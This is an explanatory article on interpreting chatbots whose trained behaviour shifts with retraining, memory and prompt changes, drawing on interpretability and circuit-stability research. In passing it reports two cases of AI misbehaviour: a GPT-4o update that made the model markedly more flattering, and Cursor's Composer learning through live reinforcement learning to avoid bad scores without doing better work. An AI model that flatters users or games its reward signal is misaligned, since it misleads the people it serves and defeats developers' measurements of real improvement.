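# Explaining the responses of chatbots whose learned rules keep changing

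## What learned rules are, and what it means to explain a response

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train on a very large body of text and then train further to answer users. Nobody writes the model's replies in advance, or the rules behind them. The rules are regularities that training leaves in the model's behaviour, such as a habit of giving a definite number when someone asks how long a thing takes, and they shift whenever the developer trains the model again. Explaining a response means finding out what produced it. Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, and tracing means working back from a particular response to its causes.

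### Rules that people can read

Older chatbots ran on hand-written rules, which made their responses easy to explain. One example is ChatScript, a scripting language that Bruce Wilcox released in 2011. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) describes a ChatScript rule as a single line with up to four parts: a type (whether it answers questions, say, or statements), an optional label, a pattern to look for in the user's words, and an output. The rule labeled MEAT looks for "do you like meat" in a question and prints "I love meat." The label appears in the program's trace, the log of what it did, so anyone reading the trace can see which rule produced the reply.

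Wrong replies are just as easy to trace. One of their rules matches the words "I", "love" and "you" in that order, with anything in between, and prints "That is sweet of you." It fires on "I love steak and I hate you." The rule's author can fix this by allowing at most two words in each gap. The rule still fires on "I do not love you", so the author adds a condition that rules out "not". Each time, the fault and the fix are on the same line. However, ChatScript by default disables a rule once it has fired, to avoid repetition, so the same question can get a different reply later in the conversation. Even in ChatScript, a full explanation therefore needs a record of the conversation as well as the rules.

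Some rule-based expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules about a subject, could explain what they were doing while they ran. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 13.4*, describe a design in which a user can respond to a question from the system by typing WHY, and the system displays the rule it is trying to apply.

Learned rules can still be readable. Some machine-learning methods produce rules that a person can read in full, such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign". Evolving fuzzy rule-based systems also revise such rules as new data arrive ("fuzzy" means that a condition can hold to a degree, as a room can be somewhat warm). The rule set may change between nine o'clock and noon, but anyone who kept a copy of the nine o'clock set can still look up which rules fired at nine, at least while the set is small enough to read. Change by itself is therefore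 mostly a record-keeping problem. Modern chatbots are harder to explain because their rules change and nobody can read them.

### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the prompt and any part of the response generated so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Numbers called weights determine how the model computes the probabilities. Models have from millions of weights to more than a trillion, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

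Suppose the text so far ends with "You can return the item within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "14" a probability of 0.25. If a hundred customers ask in the same words, about seventy will get "30" and about twenty-five will get "14", even though the model's weights are the same each time. Once the model has picked "30", the rest of the response builds on that choice.

The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights, written $\Theta$, so as to increase

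$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. In words: the weights should make each token that really came next as probable as possible. If "return within" usually precedes "30" on the shop pages in the collection, training pushes the weights towards making 30 probable there. At no point does anybody enter a fact or a rule.

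The result is good at continuing text but not yet much use as a chatbot. Post-training turns it into one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example conversations, so that it learns to produce text like the example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, something scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward signal, may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer and returns +1 or −1. Many developers also use direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on people's or another model's preferences between responses, without a separate scoring model. Some developers continue training on user feedback after release.

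The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, then training on about 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Its developers released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, from every major stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows much the same order, but the order is a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, includes one model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference optimization. It also covers three separate lines of post-training that start from one Olmo 3 base model, and one of these uses reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers don't yet know how much of what a chatbot can do comes from each stage. Van Duijn and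 colleagues mention the possibility that knowledge comes mostly from pre-training and that post-training only supplies a good way to access it.

### Why nobody can list the learned rules

A learned rule is a regularity in a chatbot's behaviour. An observer can describe one in a sentence, such as "it gives a single definite period when someone asks about refunds", which summarises the cases the observer has seen. The model may behave differently in the next case, because no entry in its file of weights corresponds to that sentence. Each training step changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the model uses the same weights for refund questions, French grammar and everything else.

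Examining a network's individual neurons does not help much. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the common finding that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and they connect it with superposition, in which a model represents $n$ concepts in $m$ dimensions with $n > m$. For example, the activity of two neurons can be plotted on a sheet of paper, with one axis for each neuron. Only two directions on the sheet can be at right angles to each other, but five arrows can still point in different directions, each representing a concept. A high reading on one neuron then fits several of the arrows, so telling them apart takes both readings. A real model has far more dimensions, so it has room for many arrows at nearly right angles. The overlap causes some interference, but this is tolerable as long as few of the concepts are active at once.

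Searching for directions in a model's activations, instead of individual neurons, gives units that are much easier for people to interpret. But one concept may still be split across several of these units, and they are far from a labelled list of the model's rules.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Nobody can look up the rule, so any explanation of a response is a claim that someone has to check. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation: plausibility, which is whether it convinces people, and faithfulness, which is whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

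Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between convincing and faithful explanations with an imaginary program that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. An explanation can therefore be convincing and even useful without being faithful, since these highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness does not help, because a person who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

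They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Measuring this remains difficult. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single measure of explanation quality is sufficient across tasks. Part of the thesis tests how reliable existing measures of faithfulness are when the explanation is a model's written-out reasoning.

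It is less clear how often plausibility and faithfulness diverge in practice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility, as judged by GPT-4o, and a causal measure of faithfulness on two sets of test questions, though it urges caution because the sample was small. Larger models tended to do better on both. This may help someone choose a model, but it gives weak grounds for believing any one explanation.

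### Causes as differences

A faithful explanation has to name causes, and the working idea of a cause in this field is counterfactual: a thing caused the response if the response would have been different without it. Because chance enters into every response, it makes more sense to compare probabilities than single outputs. For a possible cause $c$ and a response $r$,

$$\text{effect of } c = P(r \mid \text{everything}) - P(r \mid \text{everything except } c).$$

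If "within 30 days" has a probability of 0.7 with a certain help page in the prompt and 0.1 without it, the page has an effect of 0.6. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds the same approach, changing or removing something and measuring the change in output, in areas of research that otherwise have little contact with one another. Some researchers remove words from the input, some disable parts of the network, and some retrain the model without a given training example, which takes by far the most computation.

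One problem with the definition is that "without" is ambiguous until we say what replaces the thing removed. Deleting the help page, blanking out the number on it and correcting the number are three different experiments, and they may give different effects.

Backup causes are a worse problem. Suppose two pages both say 30 days and either one is enough to produce the wrong response. Removing one page changes nothing because the other is still there, so each page has an effect of zero even though the pair is wholly responsible. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by averaging what an item adds over all the groups it could join. Here a page adds 1 when it joins an empty prompt and 0 when it joins the other page, so each gets a half. But the calculation has to cover every group, and Zhang and colleagues give the number of groups as $2^n$ for $n$ items. Twenty pages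 make more than a million groups, so researchers rely on approximations.

### Four questions behind "why did it say that?"

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods by whether they look for causes in the input, the training data, or the model's internal components. Explaining a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning requires a fourth category, the rewards. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it generated itself, and the rewards determine which responses become more likely. A habit can therefore come from the rewards even if it appears in no training document.

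The answers can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A customer asks an online shop's support chatbot how long she has to return a kettle. The chatbot tells her 30 days, but the shop allows 14. Before the chatbot answered, the shop's software had put two help pages in the prompt. The current page gives the 14-day limit. Last year's page, which somebody forgot to delete, gives a limit of 30 days.

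- What in the supplied text produced the response? Last year's page. Without it in the prompt, the chatbot says 14 days.
- What inside the model produced it? A group of components that carries a number from a help page into the answer and favours whichever page comes first. With those components disabled, the current page prevails and the chatbot says 14 days.
- What in the training data produced it? Thousands of shop pages on which customers have 30 days to return things. A model that had never met them would not have leaned towards 30 to begin with, and the current page would have settled the matter.
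- What in the rewards produced it? Graders who scored short, definite answers above answers that mentioned a conflict between sources. Under different grading, the chatbot would have told her that the two pages disagree.

All of these answers are correct, because each names something without which the response would have been different. The effects don't have to add up to 1, since each of the four changes might lower the probability of "30 days" by 0.6. One answer can also change while the others stay the same. For example, if the software had placed no help page in the prompt, the correct answer about the supplied text would have been that the current page was missing. If the customer asks the chatbot for its reason and it replies that current policy allows 30 days, that explanation is plausible but false.

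In ChatScript, the same mistake would be one line with "30 days" in its output, and correcting that line would fix it completely. The shop with the language model will probably delete last year's page, as it should, and the chatbot will get the refund period right. But the preference for definite answers will still be in the weights, so the next time two pages conflict, perhaps about a delivery charge, the chatbot is likely to repeat one page's version without a caveat.

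## How a chatbot's behaviour changes after release

The shop in the kettle example can change what its chatbot tells customers by deleting one page, without changing the weights. Other changes alter the weights. A response depends on the whole version that produced it: the checkpoint, the system prompt (instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's message), the tools, the memory and the settings. Different people can change different parts, at very different speeds.

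### What happens during a conversation

The weights of the large commercial chatbots don't change as people talk to them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as a long series of slight adjustments to the weights, after which the model uses the learned weights to generate responses. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that Claude models cannot access their original training data after training.

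A chatbot can seem to learn within a conversation because the software includes the earlier messages in the prompt each time the user writes. If a customer mentions that she bought her kettle in Leeds and later asks where to return it, she may well get directions to the Leeds branch. If she opens a new conversation, the chatbot can't use that detail unless a memory feature adds it to the prompt. Her conversation can affect the weights later, but only if the developer includes it in the data for a training run.

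Researchers are working on models that would store more of what they encounter in use. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports on a method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented in October 2026. Their model holds new information in short-term components during use. In a scheduled "sleep" phase, it takes no input, moves that information into new long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generates itself. The long-term weights therefore change only while the model is offline. The method is research and is not part of a released chatbot.

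There are seven main ways in which a released chatbot's behaviour can change:

| Channel | What changes | How fast | For whom | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic post-training update | The weights | Typically every few months | Everyone who uses the model, often after a trial on a small group | Yes, by restoring the old checkpoint, which can take about a day |
| Frequent reinforcement learning on live use | The weights | Every few hours in the fastest loops | Everyone who gets the newest checkpoint | Yes, by restoring an old checkpoint, which also discards later improvements |
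| Edit to the system prompt | Text ahead of every conversation | Within hours | Everyone who uses that product | Yes, by restoring the old wording |
| Memory | Text about one user | During conversations or between them | One user | Partly, since the same fact may sit in several places |
| Retrieved documents | Text that a search adds to the prompt | As soon as the search covers the new text | Anyone whose question brings the document up | Yes, by correcting or deleting the document |
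| Switching between models | Which model answers | From one request to the next | The users or requests that the provider selects | Yes, by switching back |
| An agent's own notes | Files that the agent reads in later tasks | As soon as the agent saves them | Usually one user | Yes, by deleting the files |

### Periodic updates

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training. Staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combine them in one model, so a user who notices a difference afterwards is seeing their combined effect. Before full release, OpenAI tests the new model on sets of questions, has experts try it by hand, checks its safety, and runs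 an A/B test, which gives the model to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the old one. During that test, two people who ask the same question on the same day can get answers from models with different weights.

A developer can return a chatbot to an earlier version if it has kept the old checkpoint. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, fully restoring the earlier version took around 24 hours. Restoring the old weights does not by itself delete anything the newer version saved in the chatbot's stored memories about users.

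Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains named versions of its coding assistant, Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor added a method for correcting single mistakes. One wrong tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning hardly discourages it. The developers instead insert a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools that exist. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Training then adjusts the weights so that, for that turn only, the model's probabilities without the hint move closer to those it gave with the hint. Cursor used this method for habits ranging from coding style to how Composer communicates.

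### What providers say about learning from users

Companies can train on users' conversations in these periodic updates, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published terms for doing so. Data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can opt out, which keeps their new conversations out of training. However, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on data from its business products.

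According to the October 2026 edition of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a setting called Keep activity is on, Google uses chats to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them and suggest better responses. When it is off, Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, in which case it also collects up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats as context.

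Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users turned on a setting that allowed it, but from 25 September 2025 it could do so unless they turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company excludes incognito chats, though it may still use conversations flagged for a safety review to train its safety models. Anthropic also leaves deleted conversations out of future training.

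Opting out of having chats used for training affects only future training runs. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the company stops using a person's stored chats in new runs, but that they remain in runs that have already started and in models it has already trained. A developer can restore an older version of a model, but it has no simple way to remove one conversation's influence from a newer version.

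These terms cover what the companies may use, but they don't show that a particular conversation changed a particular model. Anthropic removes the user's ID from chats before using them, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects privacy, but it also makes it harder to connect a change in the chatbot to something one user wrote.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

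Some developers frequently retrain their models on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training loop that can give users a new Composer checkpoint every five hours.

Each cycle begins in the editor, where software records how people respond to what Composer does. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and distils them into reward signals. The training system uses these signals to calculate and apply adjustments to all the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new checkpoint for unexpected regressions with a set of tests that includes CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering tasks. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and interactions with it supply the data for the next cycle. A programmer could work with four successive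 checkpoints in one day.

Developers normally train coding models with reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the work is not. A simulated user might accept an edit that a real programmer would delete ten minutes later. Training on live use avoids that error because the users are real.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The results were:

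| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the figures are the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are proxies, since a faulty edit can stay in the code if nobody notices the fault. Through the loop, Composer also learned a few ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which Cursor then had to fix.

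It is unclear how well this would carry over to a general chatbot. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the user either keeps the edit or removes it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never report whether the answer was right, and may prefer the more reassuring of two answers. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent even in coding as assistants take on longer tasks. They think each piece of feedback will be more informative, though, because the user will be judging a finished result.

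Cursor had already used a similar loop for Tab, its feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data from it takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. They call the approach unusual, since most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers and release a new model every few months. It may become more common, as Inc. Russia reports that a startup called Trajectory sells continuous retraining to other companies. A customer connects an open model and its work applications to Trajectory's platform, which automatically retrains the model on data about how well it did. Trajectory's customers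 include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to analyse contracts and value businesses.

### Why such loops want on-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here the model. Data is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from a different one, such as last week's checkpoint.

Tab makes a good example because its choice is simple: it either shows a suggestion or stays silent. Suppose the developers want it to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

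$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Nobody enters the 25% threshold into the model. Training on these rewards should leave it there as a learned rule. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

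To improve the model, the training system needs to know which way to move the weights $\Theta$ so as to raise the average reward $J$. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the answer:

$$\nabla_\Theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\Theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\Theta \log \pi_\Theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (for Tab, the state of the user's code), $a$ is the action the model takes, $\pi_\Theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to that action, and $R$ is the reward. The formula averages, over many actions, the change in the weights that would make each action more likely, multiplied by the reward for that action. The subscript $a \sim \pi_\Theta$ means that the actions must be drawn from the model with its current weights. But as soon as the system updates the weights, all the data it has collected comes from the previous model.

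Suppose an assistant gave short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10%, and an update changed the split to 50/50. A log of 1,000 old responses, with 900 short answers and 100 long ones, now over-represents the short ones. The developers can correct for this by weighting each response by its new probability divided by its old one. Each short answer then counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each long one as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The two groups now have equal total weight, but half of any estimate of the updated assistant's behaviour rests on only 100 responses, so chance affects it much more. Reweighting can't account for kinds of answer the old model never gave, because the log contains none.

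According to Jackson and colleagues' account of Composer, the training signal from live use is noisy even with on-policy data, and it takes large batches to see progress. Off-policy data would make this harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The developers can get on-policy data from real users only by giving them the new checkpoint and seeing what they do, so they have to release often, and behaviour changes every few hours.

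### Changes that leave the weights alone

The fastest way to change a chatbot for everyone is usually to edit its system prompt. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday to tone down the flattering version of GPT-4o, and began the slower return to the old weights on Monday. Restoring the old wording completely undoes such an edit, but the edit's effects are hard to predict because the model applies the same learned rules to the new wording as to any other text.

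Retrieved documents can change answers just as quickly, and a company can set up its chatbot to create these documents from users' feedback. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with an assistant that answers questions about a shop's sales. A user asks how many orders there were in 2025. The assistant mistakenly counts test orders and answers 11,450 instead of 10,891. The user clicks thumbs down and comments that the number looks too high. A language model reads the comment and a record of how the assistant got its answer, then drafts a note asking whether the count should leave out test orders. A person who knows the data confirms that it should, and the software stores the rule where the assistant can search for it.

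Later, a different user asks about orders from January to June 2026. The assistant answers 5,734 without the stored rule and 5,451, the correct count, with it. Snowflake also tested the assistant on 33 new questions with and without its stored lessons, and reports that all three lessons helped. This is a vendor's demonstration on invented data, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it would help a real company. But anyone who wants to know why the count changed can read the rule, see who approved it and delete it, none of which would be possible if the assistant had learned the rule through its weights.

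Memory can also change a chatbot's answers for a single user. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which the chatbot added to mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the much-expanded version that the company began to release in June 2026. The process revises stored information over time, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that they went. The same question can therefore get a different answer in August than in June, even though the user has changed no settings and the developer has not changed the weights. The new system reached paying users in the United States first, so for a while answers could also depend on the user's country and plan.

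Undoing a memory takes more work than undoing an edit to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To remove a fact fully, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the matter up less but leaves the source in place. Users can read the summary, but it omits some details. ChatGPT may also list the sources it used to personalise a response, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind the response. Gemini also has an editable memory summary. If a user deletes an email in a connected app, Gemini may not reflect the deletion until days later.

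When the setting for improving models is on in a personal account, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on the chats. A fact first stored as text about one person can therefore influence the model weights used for everyone.

Agents, meaning chatbots that carry out tasks with tools, can write such text for themselves. When Gemini works on a task, it may save notes, code and other related files on a remote computer. Google keeps these partly to make the remote computer easier to use in future chats, and users can delete them in the task settings. Suppose an agent notes while booking a train that a website rejects foreign bank cards. If the website later starts accepting them, the agent may keep avoiding it because of the old note, and the user may not know the note exists.

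Behaviour can also change when nobody has altered a model, a prompt or a memory. Providers often run several models at once and choose which one handles each request. Google says one reason it processes Gemini users' data is to learn how to route requests to the new models best suited to them, and Cursor's Auto setting similarly chooses a model for programmers. If the kettle shop's provider did the same, a customer who asked about returns twice in one afternoon might get answers from two different models, and could easily conclude that the chatbot had changed its mind.

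## Why an explanation of one version may not hold for the next

Suppose the kettle shop's staff worked out on Monday why the chatbot said "30 days", and the provider released new weights on Tuesday. The explanation is still correct about Monday's response, but someone has to test whether it also fits Tuesday's chatbot.

### What an explanation is true of

An effect is the difference between two probabilities from the same version of the chatbot. In Monday's version, last year's help page had an effect of 0.6 on the answer "30 days". Suppose the update trained the model to prefer whichever page has the later date. The old page might now raise the probability from 0.1 to only 0.15, an effect of 0.05. Both figures are correct, but nobody can calculate the second from the first, so measuring it requires running the new version.

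An explanation of a chatbot's response can describe a single event or a habit. "Last year's page produced the answer a user got on Monday" describes an event and stays true, although nobody can check it once the provider has discarded Monday's version. "This chatbot repeats outdated pages" describes a habit, and it is established only for versions that someone has tested. People who ask for an explanation often want to know about the habit so they can predict what the chatbot will do next time.

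Evaluations and audits have the same limit. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the main drawback of letting a released model learn is the loss of its certification, more than the computing time. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and perhaps an outside body's sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of stored numbers. Ordinary retraining produces a different set, so the operator has to redo the checks. Liu and colleagues give no measurements for this claim, and they have an interest in it because they propose a remedy, but the timing is clearly awkward for developers who update often. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a two-week audit would end about 67 checkpoints after the one it examined.

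Liu and colleagues' remedy, in-cell learning, relies on rounding. To save space, developers often release a model with each weight stored as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose three neighbouring codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 then gets the code for 0.2. In-cell learning moves each weight only within its range, say from 0.2 to 0.23, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released codes exactly. The changes are stored in a separate file, and the operator can subtract them at any time. Using this method, Liu and colleagues wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into published Qwen3 and Gemma models.

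The model that answers users changes even though the released file stays the same. In one cycle of six updates, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, fell by 13.7 points, and 8.2 of those were lost in the first update. Liu and colleagues accordingly claim only that the operator can always recover the certified version and knows a limit on how far each weight has moved from it, not that the old checks apply to the updated model. This would help anyone who wants to re-examine an old response, but it doesn't make the old explanation true of the new weights.

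### How far mechanisms move

An explanation of an earlier version would be more likely to still hold if further training left the model's internal workings mostly unchanged. Most of the evidence on whether it does concerns circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a function. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

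*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through 300 billion tokens of pre-training in Pythia, a family of models with 154 public checkpoints each. The study covers models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and uses four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

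Attention heads that copy the right name appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Later in training, a head that had done a job might do it weakly or not at all, with other heads doing it instead. But the overall procedure stayed the same, and performance rarely fell. An explanation that named the head responsible might therefore become wrong, even though its description of the procedure would still hold much later in training. Circuits in larger models were steadier, though Tigges and colleagues also found cases where the parts shifted considerably late in training. Their study covers only pre-training, and even small models can do the tasks, so it is weak evidence about updates to a chatbot.

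Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, come closer to the kettle case. They studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training, for example when the prompt says that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned siblings, which have had post-training to follow users' instructions. For each pair, they listed the heads that most affected the choice between prompt and memory, and measured the overlap between the two lists $A$ and $B$:

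$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads have eight in common, they contain twelve different heads, so $J$ is 8/12, or 0.67. If they have nine in common, $J$ is 0.82. The researchers also calculated $J$ for the connections between components.

| Model | Follows the false sentence: base | Follows the false sentence: instruction-tuned | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections |
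|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The heads overlap far more than they would by chance, and only two or three heads per pair switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory. When the researchers disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt, the base models followed the false sentence 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Disabling five random heads in the later layers made almost no difference.

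So behaviour changed a great deal, though only for some wordings, while largely the same heads controlled it. When the false claim appeared in a fluent passage with supporting detail, the base models followed it 98–100% of the time and the tuned ones 88–99%. The explanation "these heads weigh the prompt against memory" would still have been right after post-training. "It believes what the prompt says" would have become wrong for a bare sentence but stayed nearly right for a well-written paragraph.

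Pandere and colleagues expect interpretability tools made for a base model to work on its tuned version. That seems reasonable for tools that act on heads, but is less clear for tools that depend on connections, given the 0.39 for Qwen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, also found that connections changed during fine-tuning. The changes were mostly in the middle layers, new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the earliest layers barely changed.

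### Predicting a circuit before training

Two other papers report much more movement. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, repeatedly measured how much each connection affected the output, and added up the changes to get a "circuit distance". Attention components moved about two to three times as far as MLPs. In Mistral-7B, for example, the distances (in units of $10^{-5}$) were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs on a task that involves continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, and 1.20 and 0.41 on a set of factual questions. Circuits also moved on tasks the model had already mastered, though less.

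It is hard to tell what a distance of 1.65 means for an explanation, so the researchers' practical test is more informative. Some developers use a circuit to guide further training. They find the components that matter for a task, update those and freeze the rest. The researchers did this with 800 components and compared the result with updating 800 random ones. On arithmetic, using the circuit gave no substantial advantage, though it did beat random choice when they included more components. They suspect that circuits look more useful in other research because that research mostly concerns factual knowledge, which depends more on the MLPs, and these change more slowly.

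Three of the same researchers then tried to draw the map in advance. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, predict which components will matter after fine-tuning from the weights before it. They first train the model very lightly, on 1% of the data for a single pass at 1% of the usual learning rate. This shifts the weights $\Theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\Theta$, which shows the direction in which training pushes them. They then extend the shift $K$ times and estimate each component's future effect:

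$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_{\text{now}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\Theta) + S(\Theta + K\Delta\Theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\Theta$$

Here $E(a)$ is the effect of component $a$ on the output, and $S$ is how quickly that effect changes as the weights change. The calculation is like estimating how far a car will travel by multiplying the time by the average of its starting speed and its expected final speed. Since nobody knows the right $K$ beforehand, the researchers average the results for ten values.

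To check the predictions, they fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and then found its 50 most important components. The table shows the share of those 50 that each method had predicted.

| Task | Circuit found before fine-tuning | Predicted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an earlier pattern | 22% | 28% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 36% |
| Naming who received something | 20% | 32% |
| Completing a code comment | 24% | 28% |

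The prediction is better on every task, and it also guided training better. When the researchers updated only the top 20% of individual weights, accuracy on arithmetic was 99% with the predicted map, 56% with the old map and 44% with a random choice. But even the predicted circuit missed about two-thirds of the components that mattered. The method also requires the training data, which a chatbot's users don't have. The researchers tested it only on tasks with one-token answers, whereas a chatbot's response may be hundreds of tokens long.

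These overlaps look very low compared with those of Pandere and colleagues. If 11 of 50 components match, $J$ is 11/89, or 0.12, while the heads in the conflict study scored 0.60–0.82. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Chen, Zhu and Wang count the separate weight matrices inside each head, which leaves more room for disagreement. They also trained on one narrow task until the model got everything right, while instruction tuning is much broader. And they estimate that the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so most of the components in a top-50 list have little effect.

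The studies suggest that a coarse description of a mechanism is more likely than a detailed one to remain accurate after training. But these circuit comparisons all used open models with at most 8 billion weights, and none followed a chatbot through reinforcement learning on live use.

### Differences that appear without any update

Before attributing a difference between two versions' explanations to an update, researchers need to know how much their method's results vary when the model has not changed. This variation is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. A feature is a direction in that activity that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept.

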